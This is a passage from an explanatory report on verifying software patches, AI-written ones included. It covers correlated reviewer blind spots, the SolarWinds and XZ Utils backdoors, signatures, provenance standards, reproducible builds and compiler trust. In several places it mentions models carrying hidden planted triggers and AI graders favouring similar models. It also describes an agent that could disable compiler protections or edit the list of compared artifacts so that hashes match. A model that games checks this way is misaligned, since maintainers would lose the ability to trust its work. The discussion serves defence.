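More reviewers of the same kind barely improve the second figure. Suppose that about 86 of the flaws are in a blind spot, where no reviewer of this kind can see them, and that each reviewer independently misses one in eight of the rest. These numbers give the same 20% for one reviewer and 10% for two:

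| Number of reviewers | Flaws missed by all, independent errors | Flaws missed by all, shared blind spot |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 200 | 200 |
| 2 | 40 | 100 |
| 3 | 8 | 88 |
| 4 | 2 | 86 |

A worse reviewer with different weaknesses can be a better choice. One that misses 40% of flaws, independently of the first reviewer, would leave 80 undetected, which is fewer than four reviewers with the same blind spot would leave. Such common-cause failures are easy to overlook because the approvals look the same whether or not the reviewers share a weakness.

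Reviewers with different training can still miss the same flaws, because some flaws are hard for everyone. Suppose that half the flaws are easy and each reviewer misses 5% of them, while the other half are hard and each reviewer misses 35%. Each reviewer then misses 20% overall. If two reviewers work separately, 0.25% of the easy flaws and 12.25% of the hard ones get past both of them. That averages 6.25% of all flaws, more than the 4% you would get by multiplying 20% by 20%.

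John Knight and Nancy Leveson demonstrated the problem with real programs in 1986, in *An Experimental Evaluation of the Assumption of Independence in Multiversion Programming*. Engineers hoped to make critical software safer by having several people write the same program separately and letting the versions vote on each answer. This works best if the versions fail on different inputs. Knight and Leveson had students at two American universities write 27 versions of a program that used simulated radar data to decide whether to launch a missile interceptor. After each version had passed 200 acceptance tests, the researchers ran it on a million more inputs.

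Six of the programs never failed, and each of the others gave the right answer more than 99% of the time. But on 1,255 of the inputs at least two programs failed together, roughly ten times as often as would be expected if their errors were independent. On two inputs, eight programs failed at once. Students who had never worked together made mistakes on the same difficult cases.

Critics objected that a stricter development process would have removed many of these faults. The programs were also small, and the experiment was about writing code, not reviewing it. But it showed that having people work separately isn't enough to make their errors independent.

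Language models have more in common than those students did. Their developers train them on much of the same public text, and sometimes on the output of other models. In *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025), Kim, Garg, Peng and Garg compared the mistakes of more than 350 models. On one set of questions, when two models were both wrong, they gave the same wrong answer 60% of the time. Models from the same company made more similar errors, but larger and more accurate models had strongly correlated errors even across companies.

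*Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight* (2025), by Goel and colleagues, found that when one model graded another's answers, it tended to favour models whose mistakes resembled its own. An AI reviewer may therefore be too lenient with patches from a similar model. The paper also found that models' mistakes become more alike as the models improve.

Both studies tested models that are now old, mostly on questions with fixed answers. Giving the same wrong answer is also different from missing the same flaw in a patch, so the 60% can't simply replace the 50% in the worked example. However, there is some evidence from patching itself in 1Password's study, where Linux's developers, the AI models and usually the AI grader overlooked the same mistake.

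Shared blind spots can also make a project overestimate how thorough its reviews are. Projects commonly estimate the number of undetected flaws from how much two reviewers' findings overlap. Suppose a program has 100 flaws and each reviewer finds 80, with 70 found by both. Together they have found 90. The standard formula multiplies their totals and divides by the overlap, which gives 80 × 80 / 70, or about 91 flaws. The project would conclude that about one flaw was left when there were ten. The formula assumes that the reviewers miss flaws independently, and their findings alone can't show that this assumption is wrong.

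A project can measure the overlap directly by giving its reviewers old patches with known flaws and recording which flaws each reviewer misses. Unlike the Minnesota researchers, it should get the reviewers' consent first. It should also choose flaws that became public after the models were trained.

### Choosing a different reviewer

The simplest option is to have the model that wrote the patch review it in a new conversation. The new conversation doesn't contain the reasoning that led to the patch, so the model may re-examine an assumption it made earlier. This can work quite well, and in P2Patch models found bypasses for their own patches. But a new conversation doesn't fill gaps in what the model learned about the program, or remove any hidden behaviour that someone may have planted in the model.

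A different model from the same company may know more, but it probably shares much of the training data and some of the training methods. Using another company's model reduces that overlap. It also adds protection against sabotage, since someone who has tampered with one company's training would also have to tamper with the other's. Poisoned documents on the public internet are an exception, because both companies might collect them. Results from Kim and colleagues suggest that switching companies helps less with ordinary errors than one might hope, particularly among the best models.

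Changing the method is likely to help more. Persuasive comments in a patch have no effect on a fuzzer, which may find a crash that every reader overlooked. Comparing a patched program's outputs with those of a correct version can expose wrong patches that pass every other check, as in PatchBench. Rebuilding a program independently can reveal that the installed copy doesn't match its source code, which nobody can discover by reading the source alone.

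Checks that use different methods can still share a weakness. If a maintainer uses the same mistaken bug report to write the specification for a proof, the hidden tests and the AI reviewer's instructions, all three checks may approve a patch for the wrong problem. At least one check should therefore be based on the program itself or on someone else's account of the bug.

An AI reviewer is most useful when it has to support its objections with evidence the maintainer can check, such as an input that still triggers the vulnerability. The maintainer can run that input without trusting the reviewer or repeating its analysis. An approval comes with no such input, so the maintainer has to rely on the reviewer's record of finding flaws that the other checks missed.

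## Backdoors delivered through trusted updates

A reviewer of a Python patch reads source code, but most users install a file that someone else built from that code. Their computers often download such files automatically and check little more than whether the digital signature is valid. The company SolarWinds in 2020 and the open-source project XZ Utils in 2024 both released updates that had valid signatures and contained a backdoor.

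### What a signature shows

Provenance is a record of who made an artifact, what they made it from, and how. A digital signature is a number that the publisher calculates from a file and that anyone can check. It covers a small part of the file's provenance.

The publisher creates two linked keys, a private key that it keeps secret and a public key that it gives to everyone. To sign a file, it computes the file's hash and combines the hash with the private key. For example, in RSA, a widely used method, suppose the public key is the pair 33 and 3, the private key is 7, and the file's hash is 4 (real numbers are much larger). The publisher calculates 4^7 = 16,384, divides by 33 and uses the remainder, 16, as the signature. A user's computer calculates 16^3 = 4,096, divides by 33 and gets a remainder of 4, which matches the hash of the file it received, so it accepts the file. If someone had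 altered the file in transit and its hash were 5, the remainder would not match.

Anyone could work out this private key from the public one, but real RSA keys use numbers of more than 600 digits, which makes that impractical. A valid signature therefore shows that somebody with the private key signed exactly this file. That is normally the publisher, but it could be someone who stole the key. The calculation is the same for every file, so it doesn't show whether the file is harmless.

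### SolarWinds

SolarWinds sells Orion, software that administrators use to monitor and manage their networks. Orion was a valuable target because it usually has extensive access to the machines it monitors, according to *Advanced Persistent Threat Compromise of Government Agencies*, an alert from the US cybersecurity agency CISA. Customers who installed certain updates released between March and June 2020 received a working copy of Orion containing a backdoor, which investigators named SUNBURST. If the server had internet access, the backdoor could contact the attackers, who then chose which customers to break into. The US government attributes the attack to Russia's foreign intelligence service.

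The attackers had been in SolarWinds' network since as early as January 2019, according to *Cybersecurity* (2022), a report by GAO, the US Congress's audit office. SolarWinds reported that they tested whether they could insert code into Orion in October 2019 and began inserting the backdoor on 20 February 2020. According to SolarWinds' *An Investigative Update of the Cyberattack*, they had planted a tool on the automated build system that added the backdoor during Orion builds. They never touched the company's source code repository.

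SolarWinds then signed the result, as it did every release. The signature was valid because the company had released that file and nobody had changed it since. A reviewer could have read every line in the repository and found nothing wrong.

Up to 18,000 customers downloaded the affected versions. CISA's *Joint Statement* (2021), issued in January with the FBI and other agencies, said that the attackers went on to compromise a much smaller number. In May, SolarWinds estimated that fewer than 100 customers were hacked through SUNBURST, or at most about one in 180 of those who downloaded it. The company had an interest in a low figure and based its estimate on a sample of network records, but the government's statement also supports a low figure. CyberScoop reports that the whole campaign, in which the attackers also broke in by other means, compromised nine US government agencies and roughly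 100 companies.

Because the attackers were so selective, most customers had nothing to notice. Two customers asked SolarWinds about suspicious activity that the company now thinks may have been related. It investigated one case with the customer and two outside security companies, but they did not find the cause.

The security company FireEye discovered the backdoor while investigating a break-in on its own network. Mandia (2021), in *Prepared Statement of Kevin Mandia*, told Congress that in late November 2020 FireEye received an alert that an employee's account had registered a second phone for login codes. Such alerts are common when new phones go on sale, but FireEye checked and found that the employee had not registered the phone. More than 100 staff worked on the investigation. After following almost every other lead, they reverse-engineered the compiled Orion software and found the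 backdoor. FireEye told SolarWinds on 12 December, about nine months after the first backdoored release.

In *Written Testimony of Sudhakar Ramakrishna* (2021), SolarWinds' chief executive told the Senate that code-signing practices "have proven to be inadequate". The company added checks that its compiled releases match their source code. By May 2021 it was also building its software in three separate environments, each with its own login credentials, and comparing the results. An attacker would have to make the same change in all three to avoid a mismatch.

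### XZ Utils

XZ Utils is file compression software included in many Linux systems. In 2021, Lasse Collin maintained it, unpaid and largely alone. On 29 October that year, someone using the name Jia Tan sent the project a small, harmless patch. In *Timeline of the xz open source attack* (2024), the software engineer Russ Cox uses public emails and code changes to reconstruct what followed.

Jia Tan's second patch fixed an apparent problem with reproducible builds, which let anyone rebuild a program and check that they get an identical file. More useful patches followed. In April 2022, other accounts began complaining on the project's mailing list that work was too slow and that the project needed a new maintainer. Most of these accounts seem to have had no other presence online. Collin replied that XZ was a hobby, that he had limited capacity, and that Jia Tan might take on a bigger role.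 By the end of 2022, Jia Tan could change the code directly, and by March 2023 was publishing releases.

Przymus and Durieux (2025), in *Wolves in the Repository*, classified everything Jia Tan did in the project. Most of the contributions were to documentation and translations. Jia Tan also reviewed other people's code competently, announced releases and answered users' questions. Only eight changes to the repository were malicious, all made in 2024.

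The project's trust in Jia Tan also weakened an outside check. OSS-Fuzz, a free Google service, fuzzes important open-source projects. Jia Tan became XZ's contact there and in July 2023 asked the service to stop testing a feature that the backdoor later used, giving the plausible reason that it conflicted with one of the testing tools. *On the critical path to implant backdoors* (Lins, Mayrhofer and colleagues, 2024) describes how an automatic system labelled the request ready to accept because it came from a recognised maintainer.

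On 23 February 2024, Jia Tan added the hidden code to the public repository, inside files that looked like test data. A compression program needs many such files, and people can't read them as they read source code, so nobody examined these closely. The next day Jia Tan published version 5.6.0 as a release archive, the package of source files from which Linux distributions (complete systems such as Debian or Fedora) build their own copies. The disguised files did nothing by themselves, but the archive included an altered build file that was not in the repository, and it activated the hidden code during the build.

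An extra file in the archive was not suspicious in itself, because developers of C programs often generate build files on their own computers and add them to a release. Lins and colleagues found that only 10 of about 61 important Debian packages relied directly on an archive generated automatically from the repository.

The archive also had a valid signature, and nobody had stolen a key. Collin, writing as Larhzu (2024), confirms in *xz backdoor* that Jia Tan created and signed the backdoored archives. Jia Tan was both a maintainer and the attacker, so the signature correctly identified who was responsible.

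In early March, automatic tests on Red Hat's distributions began reporting memory errors in the new version. The warning went to Jia Tan, who had the most reason to explain it away. Jia Tan published a supposed fix with a misleading explanation, quietly changed the hidden files to stop the errors, and released version 5.6.1.

Andres Freund, a Microsoft engineer who works on the database PostgreSQL, found the backdoor by chance. He told The Microsoft Threat Intelligence Podcast (2024) that he was not part of the XZ project or of OpenSSH, the remote-login software that the backdoor attacked. He was measuring the speed of some database code and wanted the rest of the computer idle, but the login program was using a surprising amount of processor time, even on failed attempts. Rejecting a login took about 0.8 seconds instead of 0.3, he reported in *backdoor in upstream xz/liblzma leading to ssh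 server compromise* (2024). He traced the delay to XZ and remembered an odd memory error from a few weeks before. Finding the backdoor "required a lot of coincidences," he wrote in the comments on LWN's *A backdoor in xz* (2024).

Freund warned Debian privately on 28 March and the public a day later, five weeks after the first backdoored release. By then the backdoored versions had reached several distributions, including Fedora, Debian, Kali, openSUSE and Arch, according to CNCF's *Malicious maintainer introduces sophisticated backdoor in xz*. Most of the affected distribution versions were pre-releases for people who test new software. Bonaccorso's *xz-utils security update* (2024) said that Debian knew of no affected stable version, and Red Hat's *Urgent security alert* (2024) said that no version of Red Hat Enterprise Linux was affected. Przymus and Durieux know of no case in which anyone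 used the backdoor.

The distributions try new versions on volunteers first, and this protected most users. But a delay helps only if somebody finds the problem in the meantime, and the SolarWinds backdoor went undiscovered for much longer than five weeks.

### The two cases compared

| | SolarWinds | XZ Utils |
|---|---|---|
| Where the harm entered | The build system | The repository (hidden code) and the release archive (the file that activated it) |
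| Claims that failed | "What people install is what somebody checked" and, as a result, "It does nothing else" | The same two, but "It does nothing else" was already false of the repository |
| Checks in place | The company's signature | The maintainer's signature, a public repository, fuzzing |
| Why the signature was valid | The company signed the file after the backdoor was in it | The attacker was an authorised signer |
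| Check that would have seen the difference | Building the same source on a separate system and comparing the results | Comparing the archive with the repository and explaining every difference |
| Known reach | Up to 18,000 downloads, fewer than 100 customers hacked | Mostly pre-release systems, no known use |
| Clue that led to discovery | An unexpected second phone | Slow logins |

The comparison for XZ would have taken some effort, since it meant finding one altered build file among many legitimate ones. Rebuilding the program from the bad archive would not have been enough, because the rebuilt copy would also have contained the backdoor. A reviewer could also have caught the hidden code in the repository by asking what each new file was for. Freund noticed that none of the tests in version 5.6.0 used the supposed test files.

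### Standards for provenance

Three open projects, in-toto, SLSA and Sigstore, extend signatures to cover how software was made. With in-toto, a project's owner signs a list of the steps from source code to finished release and names who may carry out each one. Whoever carries out a step signs a record of its input and output files. A user's computer can then check that the named people carried out the steps and that nobody swapped a file between them.

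SLSA (Supply-chain Levels for Software Artifacts) sets levels of assurance. At the first build level, the producer only has to supply provenance. At the second, a hosted build service must generate and sign the provenance, so a developer can't write it by hand. At the third, the service must also isolate builds from one another and prevent them from accessing its signing keys. Version 1.2, published in November 2025, added levels for source code, the highest of which requires two trusted people to agree to each change.

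Sigstore saves developers from guarding a private key for years. A developer or build service logs in with an existing account, receives a certificate valid for a few minutes, and signs the file. Sigstore records the signature in a public log. Lins and colleagues recommend logs of this kind as a defence against stolen keys, because the real owner can check the log for releases they didn't make.

These tools were well established by the start of 2026, but mostly optional. Python's developers replaced an older kind of signature on their releases with Sigstore, starting with version 3.14 in October 2025. npm and PyPI, the main download sites for JavaScript and Python packages, publish Sigstore-signed provenance when a project supplies it, but they accept packages without it.

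A distribution that required provenance from a hosted build service would have rejected the XZ archive, because Jia Tan had assembled it by hand. Jia Tan could then have put the altered build file in the repository, where it would have been easier to find. A rule requiring two people to approve each change would have helped less, because Collin could not have read the test files any better than anyone else. Neither release would have looked unusual in a public log, because authorised signers had made both.

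The SolarWinds attack is harder for these standards to prevent. Isolating builds would have made the attack more difficult, but attackers who control the build service can make it sign a false provenance record. In a similar case in December 2024, attackers tampered with the automated build of Ultralytics, a Python library for image recognition, and PyPI distributed a version that secretly mined cryptocurrency. The provenance record was valid because the project's real build process had produced the file. The record still helped investigators work out how the attack had happened.

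### When the author is an AI

Suppose the provenance of the python.org patch is complete and correct. It records the model and its exact version, the instructions the model received, the engineer who checked the patch, the maintainer who accepted it, and the commit that contains it. Anyone can confirm that the tools in use include the patch the maintainer accepted, which supports the fourth claim. But every entry would be just as correct if the model had missed a second command or added an upload account, so the other three claims still need testing and review.

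A human author's name offers some protection by itself, because people have reputations to lose and employers or courts can hold them responsible. Lins and colleagues consider this protection weak even for employees, since a saboteur will try to make the damage look like a mistake. It is probably weaker for AI, because a model has no career to protect and the person who ran it may not know about the flaw.

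Provenance is more useful once someone has found a problem. The XZ repository recorded which changes came from Jia Tan, so Collin could review nearly three years of work and identify the eight malicious ones. He published a clean release two months after the discovery. If a maintainer learns that a model tends to make a particular mistake, a record of which model wrote each patch would show where else to look. The model's name alone may not be enough, because the same model can write worse code when its instructions change, as CrowdStrike found with DeepSeek-R1.

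A signature also can't show that an AI wrote the code. It can establish which account submitted a change, but a person can submit a model's work as their own. Przymus and Durieux propose crediting automated changes to the tool, so that people don't build a reputation from work a machine did. This would work well for tools that submit changes themselves, but when a person submits the code, it depends on that person disclosing that an AI wrote it.

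### Does a good record justify trust in the next fix?

By February 2024, Jia Tan had done more than two years of useful work on XZ. A contributor's past work is usually the best evidence a maintainer has. Most people with that record would have gone on to do more good work, but an attacker waiting to act could have the same record.

Suppose 1,000 new contributors join various projects. 899 are careful and never submit a bad change, 100 are careless and get 5% of their changes wrong, and one is an infiltrator who behaves perfectly until someone grants them control. The projects turn away anyone who submits a bad change. After 100 changes each, fewer than one careless contributor is left on average, so their share has fallen from 10% to about 0.07%. The infiltrator is still there, now making up 0.11% of contributors instead of 0.1%. A good record is therefore strong evidence that a contributor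 isn't careless, but it doesn't make them any less likely to be a patient attacker.

A project that waits two years before trusting a contributor will deter many attackers, because few can spend that long doing real work on a compression library. But AI is making such a record much easier to fake. Przymus and Durieux think Jia Tan probably used automatic tools for some of the translations and typo corrections, and they warn that language models could further reduce the effort of building false credibility. An attacker with a good coding model could now build a respectable history in many projects at once.

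An AI model's track record is in one respect better evidence than a person's, because the same parameters that produced the last thousand patches will produce the next one, and testers can measure the error rate in days. However, a company may replace the model without changing the product's name, and the old record would then describe a different system. A model with a hidden trigger, like the ones in *Sleeper Agents*, would also have a clean record until the trigger appeared.

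A busy maintainer can therefore reasonably use a contributor's good record to decide whose patches to read first and how hard to look for ordinary mistakes. The XZ project mistakenly let the record replace other checks. Jia Tan prepared the release archives alone, was the contact for the fuzzing service, and was allowed to explain the errors that the backdoor caused. A project can give a trusted contributor plenty of work without giving them control over how others check it. The same separation makes sense for AI-written patches, where a project may be tempted to let one company's agents write the fix, choose the tests and publish the release.

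## Reproducible builds and trust in the compiler

After the Orion attack, SolarWinds began building its software in three separate environments and comparing the results. This works only if untampered builds of the same source code are identical, and by default many aren't. Reproducible Builds, a project that grew out of Debian, has spent more than ten years helping open-source developers make their builds reproducible.

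Reproducible Builds' *Definitions* calls a build reproducible if anyone with the same source code, build environment and build instructions can recreate bit-for-bit identical copies of all specified artifacts. Artifacts are the files the build is meant to produce, such as a program or an installable package, but not by-products such as logs. The build environment includes the compiler and other tools, their exact versions, and any settings that affect the result. It has to be the same because a newer compiler is likely to turn the same source into different instructions, as Reproducible Builds' *What's in a build environment?* notes.

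A reproducible build gives no protection until someone repeats it. *Reproducible Build*, a glossary entry from the open-source security foundation OpenSSF, uses the term "verified reproducible build" for one that an independent party has repeated with the same result.

### One check, step by step

Suppose Debian ships a security fix for nDPI, the library that identifies network traffic. An outsider, called a rebuilder, wants to know whether the package that users download really comes from the source code that reviewers approved. The check has five steps:

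1. The rebuilder downloads the exact source package, including the patch, and confirms its hash.
2. Debian's build machine has recorded which version of the compiler and of every other package it used. The rebuilder installs the same versions in an isolated environment, even if newer ones exist.
3. The rebuilder runs the same build instructions on a separate machine.
4. The rebuilder computes the hash of the new package and compares it with the hash of the package that Debian distributes.
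5. If the hashes differ, the rebuilder opens both packages with a comparison tool, such as the project's diffoscope, and looks for the cause.

A public service called reproduce.debian.net attempts this for every package in Debian's recent releases, as Levsen (2026), in *reproduce.debian.net*, explains.

If the hashes match, the package is what this source and these tools produce, unless an attacker has tampered with both machines in the same way. If they differ, something went differently in one of the builds, but the hashes don't show which one or whether the difference matters.

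Users also have to trust the rebuilder, so it helps to have several. Levsen, who works on Debian's rebuilding service, asked his audience at a Debian conference whether they wanted to put all their trust in him, and encouraged them to set up their own rebuilders. The June report from Reproducible Builds (2026) describes a demonstration in which a Debian computer installs a package only after two independent rebuilders have signed statements that they reproduced it.

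The demonstration applies the same rule to every package that the new one depends on, which makes the rule much stricter. If a program and its dependencies total 50 packages, each with an independent 97% chance of being reproducible, the chance that all 50 pass is only about 22%. In practice, the most basic packages are reproducible more often than average. According to the same June report, every package was reproducible in the standard container for Debian's development version, a small ready-made system that developers build on.

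### Why harmless builds differ

Many build tools write the current date and time into the files they produce, so two builds started a minute apart differ by a few characters. Any change to a file gives it a completely different hash, and the comparison fails just as it would if someone had added a backdoor. Compilers also often record the source code's folder to help programmers trace errors to the right line, so a rebuild in a folder with a different name produces a different file. Levsen's list of common causes of such differences includes "timestamps" several times, followed by build paths and "all the rest".

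Developers can usually remove these differences by setting the tools to use a fixed folder name and a fixed date, such as the date of the last change to the source. Other causes, including random numbers, the time zone, and the order in which a computer lists files, need separate fixes. Levsen counts 4,347 reproducibility bugs fixed in Debian.

A human can often see that a difference is harmless, but GNU's *Reproducible Builds* warns that checking can be difficult. If thousands of packages differ because of timestamps, nobody will examine them all, and a malicious difference could easily go unnoticed. Once nearly every package matches, a mismatch is unusual enough to investigate.

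### Debian's rule

From 2017, Debian's policy said only that packages should be reproducible. Debian's *bits from the release team* announced a stricter rule for "testing", the collection that becomes its next release. Since 9 May 2026, Debian has blocked new packages from testing if a rebuild service cannot reproduce them. It also blocks a new version of a package already in testing if the package used to be reproducible and the new version is not.

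Paul Gevers, who wrote the announcement, added in a follow-up message that developers can ask for an exception to the rule if they explain why they can't fix the problem. Older packages that have never been reproducible can also stay for now, so this check doesn't protect against tampered builds of those packages. The next release, codenamed forky, is due in 2027, according to BornHack's *Holger Levsen*.

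Levsen's slides give the rates on the day the rule took effect. These are for amd64, the type of processor in most personal computers and servers:

| Collection | Reproduced | Source packages that failed |
|---|---|---|
| Next release (forky) | 97.2% | 512 |
| Current release (trixie) | 95.6% | 803 |
| Security updates for the current release | 82.7% | 15 |

The 15 failures among security updates imply a total of only about 87 source packages, so each one moves the failure rate by more than a percentage point. But these packages deliver security patches, and for roughly one in six, an outsider could not confirm that the package matched its source.

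More recently, in late June, Reproducible Builds listed 36,485 forky packages for amd64 (95.4%) as reproducible, 1,256 as building with differences and 353 as failing to build. This percentage isn't directly comparable with the earlier 97.2%, which came from reproduce.debian.net. The June figures are from a stress test that deliberately varies the conditions to find anything that might affect a build, whereas reproduce.debian.net recreates the original conditions as closely as it can. Gevers acknowledges that some people call the reproduce.debian.net test the easy one, but argues that it checks what matters to users, which is whether anyone can reproduce the files they actually install.

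### Outside Debian

Nix, a system for building and installing packages, reached 93% reproducibility in 2024, according to a study summarised in the project's June report. Most other software is far behind. In *What's missing to have reproducible builds on PyPI*, Cannon (2026) points out that PyPI, Python's download site, still has no defined way of doing reproducible builds. Cannon thinks PyPI could add one without requiring any work from the people who upload packages.

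*No Snake Oil*, a paper that Reproducible Builds (2026) summarised in July, tested two automatic rebuilding tools on popular PyPI releases. Only 15.4% of the first tool's rebuilds and 19.1% of the second's were identical to the published packages. The researchers then wrote a program that ignores differences its rules classify as harmless. Among rebuilds from equivalent source code, it accepted 60.2% for the first tool and 78.9% for the second. This is much more useful than requiring an exact match, which most packages fail, but the result is only as reliable as the rules about which differences are harmless, and an exact match needs no such rules.

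Containers, which package a program with the system it needs, are even less reproducible. A study of 2,000 GitHub projects, summarised in February by Reproducible Builds (2026), found that only 56% of the projects' container recipes worked. Of those that worked, 2.7% gave identical results without changes to the build set-up.

Reproducibility can also decay. F-Droid, a store for open-source Android apps, rebuilds each app before publishing it. Researchers later tried to rebuild 18,904 app versions that had been reproducible the first time. They could build 83% of them, and 94% of those were still identical, so about 78% were reproducible again. Usually the obstacle was that other software the app needed was no longer available. A defender who wants to verify a patch should therefore do so when it comes out, and keep copies of everything that went into it.

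### Would rebuilding have exposed XZ Utils?

An ordinary rebuild would have missed the XZ backdoor, because the rebuilder would have started from the same altered release archive as the distributions.

*How NixOS and reproducible builds could have detected the xz backdoor* (Malka, 2025) proposes comparing builds from two different starting points. Malka is a developer of NixOS, a Linux distribution based on Nix. NixOS delivered the malicious version of XZ to its users, although the backdoor was not active there. Its developers usually avoid hand-made archives and build from the repository snapshot that GitHub generates. They couldn't do this for XZ because the tools that generate its build files from the repository need XZ to be built first. The archive already includes the generated files, so XZ can be built from it without those tools.

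Malka argues that checking whether the archive and the repository contain the same files doesn't work in practice, because many archives legitimately include extra generated files. The database project PostgreSQL has solved this by making the archive itself reproducible, but each project would have to do the same. Finding the right point in a repository's history can also be hard. In a study of 2,984 Python packages, summarised in the project's July report, using the version label failed for about 15%.

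Malka's method tests whether the extra files change the finished program. NixOS would build XZ from the archive as before, build it again from GitHub's snapshot once the other tools were available, and compare the two compiled libraries.

The library built from the archive was identical to the one built from the snapshot, both for a clean version of XZ and for the backdoored one. The backdoored version passed because the backdoor checked for certain conditions on the build system and did nothing on NixOS. The libraries differed only when Malka set one of those conditions by hand. The library from the archive was then 258 kilobytes, compared with 210 for the one from the snapshot, and it contained a function that other researchers had already traced to the backdoor.

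The method would therefore probably have exposed the backdoor if run on a system that the backdoor targeted, such as Debian or Fedora. It required XZ to build reproducibly, which XZ did in all 17 versions of the NixOS package collection, from 2017 to 2023, that Malka tested. In 12 of those versions, one or two other basic packages did not build reproducibly, so the method would not have worked for every package. It also required the repository to be free of the code that activated the backdoor. If Jia Tan had put the altered build file there as well, both libraries would have contained the backdoor and the comparison would have found no difference.

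### Thompson's argument about compilers

Rebuilders who use the same bad compiler can all get the same wrong result. Ken Thompson made this argument in his 1984 Turing Award lecture, *Reflections on Trusting Trust*. He asks how far we can trust a statement that a program contains no hidden harm, and suggests that trusting the people who wrote it may matter more.

Developers usually write a compiler in the language it compiles, so they use an older compiler to compile each new version. Suppose somebody has corrupted the older compiler so that it adds a backdoor to one particular program, such as the one that handles logins. A reviewer who reads the login program's source won't find the backdoor, because the compiler adds it during compilation.

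The reviewer might then read the compiler's source and recompile it. But the corrupted compiler could also detect when it is compiling a compiler and insert the corruption into the new copy. The corruption then survives in the compiled file even when the compiler's source is completely clean. Thompson concludes, in a passage quoted in Daring Fireball's *Ken Thompson* (2015), that "no amount of source-level verification or scrutiny" protects someone who uses untrusted code. He adds that he could have chosen any program that handles other programs, or even the code inside a processor, and that the corruption is harder to detect at lower levels.

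Independent rebuilders don't help detect a backdoored compiler if they all follow Debian's record of the build environment and install that same compiler. Their builds would all contain the same backdoor and have the same hash, which makes the compiler a source of common-cause failure.

### Diverse double-compiling

In his 2009 doctoral dissertation, David A. Wheeler worked out diverse double-compiling, a way to test for Thompson's attack. The defender needs the suspect compiler A, its source code S, and a second compiler T that can compile S, preferably one that other people wrote.

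The defender can begin by having A compile S. In the simplest case, A's developers made it by compiling S with an earlier copy of the same compiler, so the result should be identical to A. This shows that the build is reproducible, but a corrupted compiler would pass too, because it would put its corruption into the new copy. The second compiler is needed for the real test:

1. T compiles S. The result is a new compiler, A1.
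2. A1 compiles S. The result is another compiler, A2.
3. The defender compares A2 with A, bit by bit.

A1 will almost certainly differ from A, even if nobody has tampered with either. T chooses its own processor instructions, so A1 might be larger or slower. But A1 should behave as S specifies, so it should translate any program into exactly the same instructions as an untampered A would. The two should therefore produce the same file when they compile S.

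| Compiler | Made by | If A is honest | If A is corrupted and T is not |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | An earlier copy of A | Follows S | Follows S, with a hidden addition |
| A1 | T | Follows S, in T's choice of instructions | The same, with no hidden addition |
| A2 | A1 | Identical to A | Differs from A, because it has no hidden addition |

The defender has to compile twice because the first compilation removes A's influence and the second removes the harmless differences that T introduced.

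The test depends on several assumptions. S must be the complete source code from which A's developers claim to have built A. T must translate S correctly and must not add the same corruption. The compiler that S describes must be deterministic, always giving the same output for the same input. The computer that runs the test must not interfere with the files or the comparison.

T doesn't have to be trustworthy in general. It can be slow, have bugs in features that S never uses, or even contain a backdoor aimed at an unrelated program. To fool the test, an attacker would have to corrupt T too, so that it recognised S and reproduced exactly the change in A. That is difficult if T comes from a different company or is much older than A. The defender can make it harder still by repeating the test with a third compiler.

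If the assumptions hold, a match proves that A corresponds to its source code and contains nothing that S doesn't account for. It doesn't prove that S is harmless, so somebody still has to read S. That review can now reveal malicious code in A, whereas under Thompson's attack a reviewer could read every line of the source and learn nothing about the code hidden in the compiler.

A mismatch is weaker evidence, because it could come from corruption, a bug in T, a timestamp, or an instruction in S that the language allows compilers to interpret differently. Malka found that GCC, the most common open-source C compiler, did not build reproducibly in the versions of the NixOS collection from 2017 to 2021. A defender who had tested those copies might have spent a long time investigating differences unrelated to an attack.

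Wheeler gave a formal proof of the method and tested it on four compilers, including GCC and a small compiler that had been deliberately corrupted. The test detected the corruption. The method can detect Thompson's attack when a suitable second compiler exists, so Malka's description of the attack as "completely undetectable" is too pessimistic. A second compiler can be hard to find, though, because newer languages may have only one complete compiler.

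### Starting from 357 bytes

Another approach avoids relying on an existing compiler. In a bootstrappable build, developers start from a program so small that a specialist can read its processor instructions directly. They use it to build a slightly more capable tool from readable source, then use that tool to build the next, until they have a modern C compiler.

According to Malka, Guix, another Linux distribution, has a chain of this kind that begins with a 357-byte program, and NixOS developers are adapting it. The starting program is just capable enough to build a minimal assembler, a tool that turns simple written instructions into numerical form. That assembler builds a better one, and so on.

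Bootstrapping replaces the suspect compiler, whereas Wheeler's method tests it. Both still depend on people reading source code. The 357-byte starting program takes little time to review, but somebody also has to read the source of every later tool, and these tools get much larger. NixOS needs XZ early in its bootstrap chain, so a clean starting program would not have kept out the altered build file in XZ's archive. The chain also has to run on a processor, and normally an operating system, that somebody else made.

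The two approaches can help each other. In February 2026, Laurent Huberdeau announced a master's thesis on pnut, a C compiler that can build itself from readable source using any standard Unix shell (the program that runs typed commands). Pnut can then build a larger C compiler. Different people have written many such shells, so a defender can repeat the process in several and compare the results. This gives diverse double-compiling the kind of variety it needs.

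### When an AI wrote the patch or the build script

Levsen calls reproducible builds an important building block for securing supply chains, "nothing more, nothing less", and notes that insecure software remains insecure when it builds reproducibly. If nDPI's maintainers had accepted the PatchBench patch that deleted one of its features, and Debian had shipped it, every rebuilder could still have confirmed that the package matched its source.

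A match supports the fourth claim, that what people install is what somebody checked, provided that the build instructions and the compiler are sound.

The build instructions need particular attention if an AI wrote them. Suppose an agent can't get nDPI to compile, so it turns off one of the compiler's protections against memory errors. Every rebuilder follows the same script, gets the same weakened program and reports a match. *Attestable Build Chain*, a paper that Reproducible Builds summarised in June, makes the general point that rebuilding may repeat a compromised build without detecting it. A maintainer should therefore review changes to build scripts as strictly as changes to the program.

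The paper proposes recording which files a build actually opens, in a form that makes later tampering evident. Such a record might have shown XZ's build reading test files when it had no reason to, although a build that also runs the tests would read them anyway. The project's February report describes another proposal, in which the compiler produces a mathematical proof that it made a given output from a given source. A receiver could check the proof without repeating the build, but would still need to trust the compiler named in the proof, so Thompson's problem would remain.

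An agent asked to make the hashes match may also take a shortcut. The definition of a reproducible build leaves the authors to specify which artifacts must be identical, so the agent could remove the differing file from that list, or add a rule that treats the difference as harmless. This would be the same kind of cheating as editing a test to make a patch pass. The maintainer should decide what the comparison covers before the agent starts work, and keep the list where the agent can't change it.

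Comparing hashes is one of the easier checks to protect because standard hashes have many independent implementations. A maintainer can run two of them and doesn't need a new one from an AI. Tools that decide which differences between builds to ignore are harder to replace and deserve more suspicion, especially if the model that wrote the patch also wrote their rules.

Thompson's remark about programs that handle other programs also applies to coding agents. When an agent submits only source code, people can at least read everything it produced. If it also compiles the program and uploads the binary, users have to trust the agent much as Thompson's audience had to trust a compiler, because nobody can easily read a binary. A project can avoid this by accepting only source code from the agent and building the release on a machine the agent can't control.

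### A compromised security scanner

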